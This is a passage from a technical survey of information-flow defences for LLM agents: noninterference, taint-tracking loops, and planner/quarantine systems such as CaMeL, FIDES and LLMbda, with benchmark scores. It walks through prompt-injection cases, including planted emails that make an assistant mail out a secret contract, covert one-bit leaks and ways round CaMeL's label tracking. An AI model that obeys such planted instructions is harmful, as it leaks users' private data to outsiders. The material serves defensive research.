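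For integrity, the contract stays the same and the outsider's message changes. This is very close to Goguen and Meseguer's original comparison, which deletes the outsider's inputs. Here, that means running the assistant without his mail. We now compare the assistant's tool calls in the two runs. Without the message, it calls only read_mail. With the message, an injected assistant also calls read_file and send_mail, so the outsider has influenced its actions. An assistant that resists the instruction makes the same calls both times. Its summary will still differ because one inbox contains an extra message, but the summary is labeled untrusted, so untrusted data may influence it.

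The comparison must include each tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended and still pay the wrong person, without having read any instructions from the attacker. Comparing two runs with different account numbers would expose the problem.

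One matching pair of runs is weak evidence of noninterference. If the assistant writes to the outsider only when the price exceeds 5 million, a test with prices of 1 million and 2 million would find no difference. The definition covers all pairs, but a monitor that watches one run observes only half of any pair, which limits what it can determine.

The result also depends on what the observer can see. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) distinguishes an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, one who also knows when each step happens, and one who can also see which requests the monitor refuses. An assistant that takes more steps before replying when the contract is long may be secure against the first attacker but leak the contract's length to the second. Denning excluded covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load, so a proof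 in her model wouldn't rule out leaks through them.

### Flows without copying

A program can reveal a secret without copying any of it:

```
reply := "no"
if price > 5,000,000 then reply := "yes"
```

A line such as "reply := price" would be an explicit flow, because it copies the price directly. The program above contains an implicit flow, in which the price decides what the program does. The reply reveals whether the price exceeds 5 million even when the assignment in the second line never runs, because the reply "no" shows that the price is not above that amount. Denning concluded from a similar example that a checker can't just monitor the operations that a program carries out. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a check that examines the program's text before it runs and can prove that results labelled nonconfidential do not depend on confidential inputs.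 The check was simple enough to include in most compilers of the time.

Agents make choices like this constantly, because the model reads a document and then decides which tool to call. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an injected instruction makes an agent send an email that reads "rich!" if an account balance exceeds a threshold. A filter that searches outgoing mail for the balance would find nothing. The two-run test catches the leak because the attacker gets an email in one run and none in the other.

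The conversation with the model can carry a secret in the same way. In another of their examples, a program asks the model to remember that *x* is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it tells the model to set *x* to true, and later it asks for the value of *x*. The model's answer contains the secret even though no program variable has stored it. Their system stops this program at the second message, because whether the program sends that message depends on a secret and the conversation has a public label.

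### Models that sample their outputs

Both formulas assume that the same start always leads to the same run. A language model usually samples its words at random, so two runs with the same contract can produce differently worded replies. The two-run condition would then fail even though nothing leaked.

The remedy is to compare probabilities. Write μ<sub>*s*</sub>(*q*) for the probability that a run from state *s* finishes with an outcome that looks like *q* to the observer. Probabilistic noninterference requires that

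*s* ≈<sub>*n*</sub> *t* ⇒ μ<sub>*s*</sub>(*q*) = μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*q*), for every *q*.

Suppose the assistant signs its mail either "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, whatever the contract contains, the condition holds. If it chooses "Kind regards" 80% of the time under one contract and 20% under another, the condition fails. The outsider could not be sure from a single message which contract Ann has, but after a few dozen he could be fairly sure.

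Some runs never finish, because the program loops or a monitor stops it. If the secret affects whether a run finishes, an outsider learns something about the secret when it doesn't. Most guarantees allow this leak because a monitor that stops a run just before a secret escapes may itself make finishing depend on the secret. For programs without randomness, the termination-insensitive form requires only that two runs differing only in their secrets look the same to the outsider if both finish.

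With randomness, the right weakening is less obvious. Garby and colleagues first tried requiring equal probabilities among the runs that finish, and found that this was the wrong definition. For example, suppose the assistant answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, whatever the contract contains, but under contract B the monitor blocks every "yes". Among finished runs, the answer is "yes" half the time under contract A and never under B, so this definition would reject the assistant, even though the only difference between the two cases is that some runs under B produce no answer.

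Their definition accepts two sets of probabilities if a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both at every outcome. This amounts to

Σ<sub>*q*</sub> max(μ<sub>*s*</sub>(*q*), μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*q*)) ≤ 1.

In the example, the larger probability is ½ for both "yes" and "no". These add up to 1, so the assistant passes. If it always answered "yes" under A and "no" under B, the sum would be 2 and it would fail. The signatures also fail, with a sum of 1.6. When every run finishes, the condition requires the two sets of probabilities to be equal. Otherwise, the distance between them, defined as half the sum of their absolute differences, is at most the average probability of not finishing. An agent that finishes 98% of its runs under either contract can shift the probabilities of its visible outputs by at most 2 percentage points. Garby and colleagues proved the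 property for every program in their agent language, including programs that run code written by the model.

The tolerated leak becomes dangerous when it can be repeated. Garby and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, an agent system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it while tracking flows. The interpreter sits inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track flows. Whether the monitor blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an adaptive program can use the loop to get the answer to one yes-or-no question after another. It needs at most 20 questions to determine a secret price in whole dollars below a million. A guarantee about a single run does not cover the loop around it, so the theorem has to describe a system that includes the loop.

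### A useful assistant violates the property

Dongol considers an assistant that Alice has authorised to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. The secrecy test compares two runs with the same request but different calendars, with Alice free on Tuesday in one and on Thursday in the other. The person asking receives different replies, which violates noninterference. The integrity test compares two runs with the same calendar, only one of which includes a request. The assistant replies in that run and sends nothing in the other, so an outsider has influenced its actions. The assistant therefore fails both tests even though it does what Alice wants.

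An assistant would satisfy noninterference if it never replied to anyone, or if it sent everybody the same message on a fixed schedule, whatever the calendar and the inbox contained. Alice could relabel her calendar as public, but then the policy would also allow the assistant to publish it. Noninterference also doesn't distinguish Alice's assistant from a compromised one. The assistant in Dongol's second example also holds a private reset code, which it sends to an attacker whose email asks for it. Noninterference rejects both assistants, although only the second has betrayed its user. Telling them apart requires stating which disclosures and influences are intended.

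Agents also complete fewer benchmark tasks when these policies are enforced. In Girrens and Wang's system, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker rejects the plan if its data flows would violate either the secrecy order or the trust order. On AgentDojo, the checker reduced the success rate of the attack they tested to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On their own version of the benchmark, in which later requests reuse earlier results, it fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from the integrity check, which rejected plans that passed untrusted tool outputs to actions requiring more trust. Some of these rejections may have been unnecessary, because the checker works from labels and doesn't compare actual runs. But many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information, such as paying the amount on a supplier's invoice,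 and even a checker that enforced noninterference exactly would have to reject them.

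## Taint tracking: carrying labels through an agent as it runs

Noninterference compares runs, but a monitor deciding whether to allow a tool call can observe only the current run. Taint tracking works within that run by labeling every piece of data that enters the system and giving each result the combined label of its inputs. When the model proposes a call, the call already has a label that records where its contents could have come from, and a policy can check the label without interpreting the contents.

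### The labelled loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop. The program still keeps the conversation so far, and now also keeps a single label for the whole conversation.

1. The conversation starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. Both normally count as trusted and public, the least restrictive label.
2. Whenever a new message arrives, the program appends it and updates the conversation's label from ℓ<sub>c</sub> to ℓ<sub>c</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>m</sub>, where ℓ<sub>m</sub> is the message's label and ⊔ is the join, which Denning wrote as ⊕.
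3. The program sends the whole conversation to the model and gives the reply the conversation's label.
4. If the reply is text for the user, the loop ends. If it is a tool call, the tool's name and every argument take the reply's label.
5. The program checks the labelled call against the policy. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run.
6. If the check succeeds, the tool runs, and its result gets the label

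ℓ<sub>result</sub> = ℓ<sub>call</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>read</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>1</sub> to ℓ<sub>n</sub> are the labels of the arguments and ℓ<sub>read</sub> is the join of the labels of all the data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label. The result becomes the newest message, and the program goes back to step 2.

The published algorithm ends the run when a check fails, but in the version that Costa and colleagues tested, the model gets an error message and can try something else.

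Step 3 is very cautious. The program can't tell which parts of the conversation the model used, so it assumes the model used all of them. The rule about writing in step 6 carries labels beyond a single conversation, so if the assistant saves untrusted text in a file, a later conversation that opens the file becomes untrusted too.

In the tests, a wrapper around each tool attached the first labels to each field of the tool's output. The email wrapper treated a message's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have forwarded it to others. A mail server can often authenticate a sender's address, so a system could trust the address while distrusting the body. The wrappers are part of the trusted base, so if one marks a stranger's message as trusted, the checks will allow calls they should block, without raising an error.

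### Labels that list readers

An office needs finer labels than "secret" and "public", since Ann's contract may go to some colleagues and not to others. Costa and colleagues therefore use the set of people who may read a document as its secrecy label. Anything made from two documents may go only to people who may read both, so the join is the intersection of the sets:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

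A label with fewer permitted readers is more restrictive, and everyone may read public data. Data with permitted readers *S* may flow to a channel that reaches the people in *R* if everyone in *R* is also in *S*.

Intersecting the sets of permitted readers quickly shrinks the audience for an agent's output. Suppose Ann's inbox contains a message from Ben and another from Carla, each readable only by its sender and Ann. Once the assistant has read both, only Ann may see anything it writes. It can't thank Ben for his message, because the program can't verify that the reply contains nothing from Carla's.

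A trust label can likewise be the set of people who may have contributed to the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because anyone who could influence either document could influence the result. The checks below need only the simpler labels, trusted and untrusted.

### The two checks

The trust check applies to consequential calls, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. It allows a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The reader check applies to calls that send data, and allows them only if every recipient is permitted to read the data.

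Say that Ann and Ben may read the contract. The checks then treat four emails as follows:

| What the assistant tries to send | Trust check | Reader check |
|---|---|---|
| The contract to Ben, at Ann's request | allows | allows |
| The contract to the outside lawyer, at Ann's request | allows | denies |
| Thanks to the outsider, after reading only his message | denies | allows |
| The contract to the outsider, after reading his message | denies | denies |

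The reader check alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. An outsider can still make the agent act, but can't make it send data to people who aren't allowed to read it. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text gets the agent to create a calendar event with no participants. The policy that Costa and colleagues used allowed this because the event disclosed nothing to anyone.

The trust check alone lets secrets out, but only in a conversation that contains no untrusted text. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional, and relate the rule to robust declassification (declassification is the deliberate release of secret data). The assumption is reasonable when Ann asks for the contract to go to the lawyer, but it fails when the model picks the wrong address from the directory. The reader check would catch that mistake.

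If a policy requires both checks, data leaves only when no untrusted text could have influenced the call and every recipient is allowed to read the data. The drawback is that Ann can't send the contract to her lawyer until somebody adds the lawyer to its readers.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues chose a rule for each tool. Adding people to a calendar event required both the trust check and the reader check. Sending an email required only the reader check, so an injected email could still go to people allowed to read its contents. They also made the reader check reject messages that contained an untrusted link, because a web request can carry data out. For payments, they applied the trust check to the decision to call the tool and ignored the labels of the arguments. An untrusted account number could therefore pass if the agent handled it without bringing it into the conversation.

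### Ann's assistant, label by label

Suppose the planted message is the only mail today, the contract is a trusted document that Ann and Ben may read, and the policy applies both checks to send_mail and neither to reading. If the injection works, the labels develop like this:

| Event | Label of the new message | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann asks for a summary | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
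| The model requests read_mail | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| read_mail returns the planted message | untrusted, {Ann, outsider} | untrusted, {Ann, outsider} |
| The model requests read_file for the contract | untrusted, {Ann, outsider} | untrusted, {Ann, outsider} |
| read_file returns the contract | untrusted, {Ann} | untrusted, {Ann} |
| The model requests send_mail to the outsider | untrusted, {Ann} | the monitor denies the call |

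The contract arrives with a stricter label than it has on disk. The request for it came from a conversation that the outsider may have influenced, so the result is untrusted, and its readers are {Ann, outsider} ∩ {Ann, Ben} = {Ann}. The trust check then fails because of the planted message, and the reader check fails because the outsider isn't in {Ann}. A French translation of the contract, or a single word about its price, would have the same label, so rewording the email wouldn't get it past the checks.

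The model could also put the price into a web address and call fetch_url. The reader check stops this only if the policy's author has listed fetch_url as a tool that sends data and counted whoever runs the server as a recipient.

After the refusal, the model can still write its summary, which has the label (untrusted, {Ann}), and Ann is allowed to read it. Neither check applies to text for the user, so the outsider can influence what Ann reads. He might have the assistant tell her that his invoice is overdue, and she might then pay it herself. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, but because the summary has the correct label, the program can warn Ann that it draws on untrusted text or refuse to show it.

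### Why one document blocks later work

Suppose the model reads the contract for Ann but ignores the planted instruction, and Ann then asks it to send the contract to Ben. Her new message is trusted, but the model's reply comes from a conversation that still contains the outsider's message, so the trust check denies the call. The reader check also denies it, because Ben isn't in the reader set {Ann}, even though he may read the contract itself. A join never makes a label less restrictive, so no further message from Ann can get the call allowed, and she has to start a new conversation.

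Many of the AgentDojo tasks that failed under the policy failed for this reason. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. Once the agent has read the file, the trust check blocks the payment. An unnecessary tool call can also make a task fail. One task named the Slack channel the agent needed, but the agent listed all the channels first, and their names were untrusted.

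Retries also spread taint. Garby and colleagues found this when they built an agent whose model writes a program, runs it and uses any errors to write a better one. If the first attempt reads a web page and then fails, everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted. Their agent therefore tests its drafts on simulated tools, whose outputs are trusted, and runs only the finished program on the real tools. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

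### Measuring influence inside the model

As another remedy, Costa and colleagues point to a method that identifies which messages influenced the reply and has the model generate the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply then needs only their labels.

Any input token (a word or part of a word) may slightly affect any later token, so labels that track every influence soon cover nearly everything. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates, in bits, how strongly a particular passage affects the model's next token.

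A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF considers what would happen if small random noise *U*, with variance τ, were added to the embeddings of one passage while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Let *Y* be the token that the model then produces. The flow from the passage is the mutual information between the two, which is how much *Y* reveals about *U*:

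*I*(*U*; *Y*) = *H*(average of π<sub>*U*</sub>) − average of *H*(π<sub>*U*</sub>).

Here π<sub>*U*</sub> is the model's probability distribution over next tokens when the noise is *U*, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the noise never changes the distribution, the two terms are equal and the flow is zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so GIF replaces the model near the given prompt with a linear approximation, for which the mutual information has a formula:

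½ log det(*I* + τ*AA*ᵀ), where *A* = *F*<sup>1/2</sup>*WJ*.

In this formula, *I* is the identity matrix. *J* describes how the model's internal state changes in response to small changes in the passage, *W* turns that state into a score for each possible next token, and *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how much the token probabilities *p* change when the scores change.

In one example, an agent that screens job applicants is told to recommend only people with five years of experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but his CV contains an instruction to recommend him anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. Of the information flowing into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to everything else. A policy could use these measurements to block the recommendation, whereas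 blocking every recommendation influenced by a CV would make the agent useless.

GIF caught nearly all the violations across three agent benchmarks and six open-weight models, though that figure doesn't count false alarms. Štorek and colleagues also tested GIF with a small language model that judges the flows it flags. The combination matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than an eightieth of the cost. Measurements on a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so GIF may be usable where the larger model's internals are inaccessible. But the judge is a language model, so planted text may be able to fool it.

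The guarantee behind GIF is narrower than these results suggest. Štorek and colleagues prove, assuming that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt, that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(τ) as τ → 0.

The term *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than the variance of the noise. The bound therefore concerns how very small changes to one passage of one fixed prompt affect one next token. An attacker writes the whole message, so he isn't limited to small changes.

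When the model is almost certain of its next token, *F* is close to zero, and so is the score. Suppose the planted message makes the model almost certain to write the outsider's address. A little noise wouldn't change that, so GIF would report hardly any flow into the address, even though the model would have written something else without the message. GIF may still detect the influence at other tokens, where the model was less sure. The GIF paper reports checking its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and notes that this doesn't verify any deployed model. A system that removed labels whenever GIF's score was low would replace a rule that covers every possible message with one that has worked in tests.

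### What the loop guarantees

Even the cautious loop guarantees less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues claim that it can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, on the assumption that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation. Take the tool calls that the agent made in a run, with their arguments. Together they amount to a function *g*, which turns the initial contents of the company's files and mailboxes into the final contents. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

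*d*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *d*<sub>2</sub> ⇒ *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ≈ *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>),

where *d*<sub>1</sub> is the actual initial contents, *d*<sub>2</sub> is any other initial contents, and ≈ means that an outsider can't tell the two apart. Noninterference reruns the assistant on the changed files and lets it make different choices. Explicit secrecy replays the same calls.

Suppose a tool mails a file to an address without showing it to the model. If the assistant uses it to send the contract to the outsider, a replay with a different contract sends a different email, so the run violates explicit secrecy. If the assistant instead reads the contract and mails the outsider the word "yes" because the price is above 5 million, the replay sends "yes" whatever the new price is. That run satisfies explicit secrecy even though the outsider has learned something about the price.

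The definition of explicit secrecy is weaker still, because the replay keeps each call's arguments fixed. If the model reads the contract and types its full text into an email, the replay sends the same text again, so this run also satisfies the definition. The loop with the reader check is stricter than the definition requires and would block both emails, because anything the model writes after reading the contract has the contract's restrictions.

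Information can still leak through calls that the policy doesn't check and through calls that the agent doesn't make. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something from its decisions. The model also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because enforcing noninterference would essentially mean that, once an agent had used a tool that may read secrets, it could no longer use any tool that may write public data. After opening the contract, for example, the assistant couldn't add a lunch to a public calendar. They argue that explicit secrecy, together with rules about the agent's actions, is enough to stop most practical injection attacks, and that phone privacy monitors and web browsers have made the same compromise.

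Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, since a program can then leak efficiently through its choices. This is a serious problem for agents whose model writes code. Their interpreter keeps an extra label for the decisions that led to the current step, and every result computed at that step inherits it. If a program sends an email only when a secret price is high, the email is labelled as secret even if it contains only one fixed word.

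### Fenton's leak

Such a label still isn't enough if the program can change labels as it runs. The classic example goes back to Fenton, who published on the subject in 1974, and Denning. Here is a version for Ann's contract, in which only the price is secret:

```
small := true
big := true
if price > 5,000,000 then small := false
if small then big := false
send big
```

Suppose the tracker marks a variable as secret whenever the program assigns to it under a secret condition. If the price is 6 million, the third line sets small to false and marks it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, because small is false. The variable big stays true and public, so the program sends "true". If the price is 4 million, the third line does nothing, and small stays true and public. The fourth line then sets big to false, and big stays public because the condition is public, so the program sends "false".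 Either way, the outsider learns whether the price exceeds 5 million, and the tracker reports no violation.

The tracker fails because it marks a variable only when an assignment runs, but skipping an assignment also reveals information. When the price is 4 million, `small` is true only because the price is low, yet the tracker leaves it unmarked, since no assignment that would mark it has run.

Garby and colleagues found this leak in the interpreter of CaMeL, an agent system whose model writes programs. Each use leaks at most one bit, but the interpreter doesn't stop a program that does this, so the program can repeat it any number of times in a single run. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made it trusted. Both flaws were in the code that tracks labels, which is part of the trusted base.

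The standard repair, due to Austin and Flanagan, stops the program when it is about to change a public variable under a secret condition. With a price of 6 million, the program above would stop at the third line. With 4 million it would still send "false", so an outsider who receives nothing can guess that the price is high. Each run can therefore still leak up to one bit, but the program can't continue and leak another unless an untracked retry loop like CaMeL's restarts it.

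The loop that Costa and colleagues describe has a similar gap between conversations, because it changes a file's label only when a tool may have written to the file. Suppose a public note contains the word "no". In one conversation, the assistant reads the contract and overwrites the note with "yes" only if the price is above 5 million. In a new conversation, which starts with a clean label, it reads the note and tries to send it to the outsider. If the price was above 5 million, the note's label now allows only the contract's readers, and the monitor denies the call. Otherwise, the note is still public and the outsider receives "no". To close the gap, the loop would have to refuse the write in the first conversation, a restriction that Costa and colleagues rejected as too severe.

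## Separating planning from reading: agent systems and their measured results

The labelled loop stops Ann's assistant from sending mail after it has read a stranger's message, because the message is in the conversation of the model that chooses the tool calls. Several systems keep such messages out of that conversation by using two models: a planner that chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and can't call any tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this arrangement for large language models (LLMs) in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern".

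Suppose Ann asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail and send the summary to Ben.

1. The planner requests read_mail.
2. The surrounding program runs the tool, stores the messages in a variable called mail_1, and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of mail_1, and the program passes the messages to the quarantined model.
4. The program stores the reply as summary_1 and again gives the planner only the name.
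5. The planner requests send_mail with Ben as the recipient and summary_1 as the body. The program replaces the name with the stored text just before the tool runs.

The planted instruction reaches the quarantined model, which may well obey it. But that model can only write text, and the planner has already taken Ben's address from Ann's request. Costa and colleagues point out that the outsider could still make the summary empty. He could presumably make it misleading too.

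The pattern protects the choice of actions but doesn't check the data that goes into them. An outsider's account number can still end up in a payment that Ann asked for, and a summary can still contain figures that Ben shouldn't see. The systems below therefore combine the pattern with labels.

### When the steps depend on the data

Some tasks suit this arrangement much better than others. Costa and colleagues describe a task *t* by the user's request, the available tools and a set *D* of possible starting contents for the files and mailboxes. For each starting content *d*, let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task, ignoring queries to the model. The task is data independent if

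⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the files and mailboxes contain. Ann's summary for Ben is such a task. The assistant reads the mail, has it summarised and sends the result, whatever the messages say.

Now suppose Ann asks the assistant to check her mail and add any requested meeting to her calendar. The right sequence of tool calls depends on whether her inbox contains a meeting request, so no single sequence works for every inbox. A planner that sees only the name mail_1 can't tell whether there is a request. If it reads the messages to find out, the outsider can influence it again.

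Costa and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the quarantined model answers only yes or no, and the planner sees that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The outsider can still cause or prevent a calendar entry, and because the answer comes from untrusted text, the policy has to make an exception for it.

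Even this doesn't help if Ann says "read the landlord's letter and do what it asks". The planner would need the letter's instructions to choose its next call, and following instructions in a document is what a prompt injection is meant to cause.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planner write the whole plan before any tool runs. It takes the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a policy for each tool. The planner translates the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the meeting task, the program would amount to something like this:

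```
mail := read_mail()
asked := quarantined("Does anyone request a meeting?", mail)
if asked = "yes" then
    details := quarantined("Give date, time, participants", mail)
    add_event(details)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and the planner sees neither the mail nor the answer. The outsider can influence whether the event appears and what it says, but he can't add a line to the program. This design handles tasks whose steps depend on data if the planner can foresee the possible cases.

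Every value in the program carries a label that records where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are tags on data and don't grant their holder a right to act. The interpreter derives each new value's label from the labels of its inputs. Before each tool call, it runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the labels of the arguments. A policy for send_mail might require that every recipient be allowed to read the body. If the program fails, the planner receives a censored error message and writes a new program.

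As Girrens and Wang note, policies of this kind can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't, but the system's security then depends on each one being written correctly. The trusted base also includes the user's request, the interpreter and the code that labels tool outputs. No theorem covers the whole system, and the CaMeL paper calls formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. A proof would have exposed mistakes like the leaks that Garby and colleagues found in the interpreter and its retry loop.

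Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise practical objections on behalf of a security company. An organisation with hundreds of tools would accumulate inconsistent and duplicated policy functions. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so someone may trick Ann into pasting a hostile prompt as her own. The second model also adds delay. They give one to two seconds per request for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so reading ten messages one at a time would take more than ten seconds.

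### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the conversation

Costa and colleagues built the FIDES agent on their labelled loop. Its planner works step by step, as an ordinary agent does, so it can react to tool results as long as they are trusted.

When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation. It stores any part that would make the conversation's label more restrictive in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name. The other parts stay visible. If a message has a trusted timestamp but an untrusted subject and body, the planner sees the timestamp and two variable names, and the conversation's label doesn't change.

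The planner has two ways to use a hidden value. It can ask the quarantined model about the value, and the answer goes into a new variable with the combined label of the conversation and the inputs. It can also inspect the variable that holds the value, which brings the contents into the conversation and raises the conversation's label, so the checks may block later calls.

When the planner names a variable in a tool call, the program fills in the stored value and that value's label. A call to send_mail can therefore have a trusted recipient and an untrusted body, and a policy can allow this combination. Ann can also have her mail summarised and then ask for the contract to go to Ben. The summary hasn't tainted the conversation, and the planner passes the contract by variable name, with a label that still lists Ben as a reader.

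The guarantee is the same as for the labelled loop, explicit secrecy together with the label checks. It holds for this particular loop with any set of tools, provided that the tool wrappers assign correct labels, the policies are correct, and the program that hides and restores the values works correctly.

### LLMbda: isolation as something a program does

CaMeL and FIDES build the division between the two models into their architecture. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that lets programs create the division themselves. The language treats the conversation with a model as part of the program's state, so a program can send a message, receive a reply, copy the conversation for a temporary side task, or clear it.

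These operations are enough to build a quarantined model. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, sends the untrusted text to the model there, keeps the reply and discards the copy. The main conversation never contains the text, and the reply has an untrusted label. A program that skips this isolation is no less secure, because labels follow every value and conversation, and the interpreter stops any protected call that uses an untrusted result.

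The noninterference theorem of Garby and colleagues covers every program in this language. They wrote both the proof and the interpreter that calls the model in Lean. They also proved that the interpreter's results have the same probabilities as in the language's mathematical definition, assuming that each reply is a random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. The proofs therefore cover the code that runs the agent, apart from components such as the one that sends requests over the network. A proof about a simplified model of an agent would not have caught errors in that code.

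The theorem also treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. A real mail server isn't, so the developer must correctly label what it returns and place a check in front of every sensitive tool. If a program never relabels untrusted data as trusted, even a compromised model can't write a plan with more authority than the developer's tool library allows. Programs may relabel data, however, which weakens the protection against outside influence but, by a second theorem, never weakens the protection of secrets.

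Garby and colleagues tested the language by using it to write Randori, their agent that practises on simulated tools. Randori's planner may include relabelling steps in the finished program, and chooses them before seeing any outside data.

### GAAP and SPA: private data and memory

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that protects a user's private data even if the planner is hostile. Suppose Ann asks her assistant to check her in for a flight. The planner sees the names of the stored items, such as "date of birth", but not their values. Its plan refers to an item by name, and the interpreter looks up the value and labels it. Before sending the value to the airline, GAAP checks a permissions table, in which each entry records whether a particular item may go to a particular outside party. If the table has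 no entry for that item and the airline, GAAP asks Ann and can store her answer for next time.

GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. If Ann later wants to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing her passport number, because the airline has already received that number. Annotations on each tool record which parties a call reaches and what it may return, which avoids some needless questions to Ann. The trusted base consists mainly of GAAP's own code, the annotations and Ann's answers. The guarantee covers only confidentiality, so an injected agent could still delete Ann's calendar. Stanley and colleagues report that GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in their tests and reduced the task completion rate by at most 10%.

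SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, checks a whole plan before any tool runs. Its planning language has only six kinds of step, so that the checker can trace labels through the plan. If the plan fails the check, the request fails, and the planner gets no second attempt because feedback from the checker or from tools could carry hostile data back to it. SPA stores results with their labels and shows later planners only a description, such as "invoice details", with the format and purpose of the stored value. If a later plan retrieves a stored invoice, the value is still untrusted, and the checker can block the plan from using it to set the payee. The system trusts the user's request, the labels and the policy for each tool.

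### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo, the main benchmark for these systems, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals for each of its four environments. In an attack run, the benchmark plants an instruction in data the agent is likely to read during the task. The version Girrens and Wang used has 949 pairs of a task and an attacker goal.

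The evaluations of FIDES and SPA both used an attack called "tool knowledge", in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has and names the calls the agent should make. Automatic checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks completed, and attack success rate is the share of attacker goals achieved.

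### FIDES's scores with 2024 models

Costa and colleagues (2025) ran their tests on OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, a basic planner that reads everything carried out 152 injections by their manual count. FIDES without checks carried out 21, because its planner sometimes inspected a hidden variable and then followed the instructions in it.

With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no attacks that got past the policy. AgentDojo's own scorer still counted three successful attacks against FIDES, all in the Slack environment. When they reviewed such cases, they found that the scorer sometimes recorded a success even though the policy had blocked the tool. In other cases, the policy had allowed the action, for example a Slack message that contained no links and disclosed nothing. An attacker who only wanted the agent to post a harmless-looking message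 might therefore still have succeeded.

The basic planner also had zero injections once the same checks were on. The checks account for the security, and hiding data in variables serves to keep the agent useful under them. This table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed without an attack, using GPT-4o:

| Environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, checks |
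|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same checks. With o1, the advantage was 16 points. FIDES did worse on travel because the policy already allowed most travel tools in tainted conversations, so hiding data brought no benefit, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

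Tasks that depend on what the agent reads make up about 5% of workspace tasks, but 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Much of the utility lost in banking and Slack comes from what the policy forbids, so a better model would recover only part of it. The tests didn't include the restricted yes-or-no answers that Costa and colleagues propose for such tasks.

Some of the successes were also luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted subject lines, so the planner judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

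### Newer scores

Garby and colleagues (2026) ran Randori on the banking environment, with 16 tasks and 9 attacks per task. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, as well as Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They also reran CaMeL on two of the three. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, over three runs per task:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
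|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori, checks on, no relabelling | not run | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7 | not run | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5 | not run | 37.5 |

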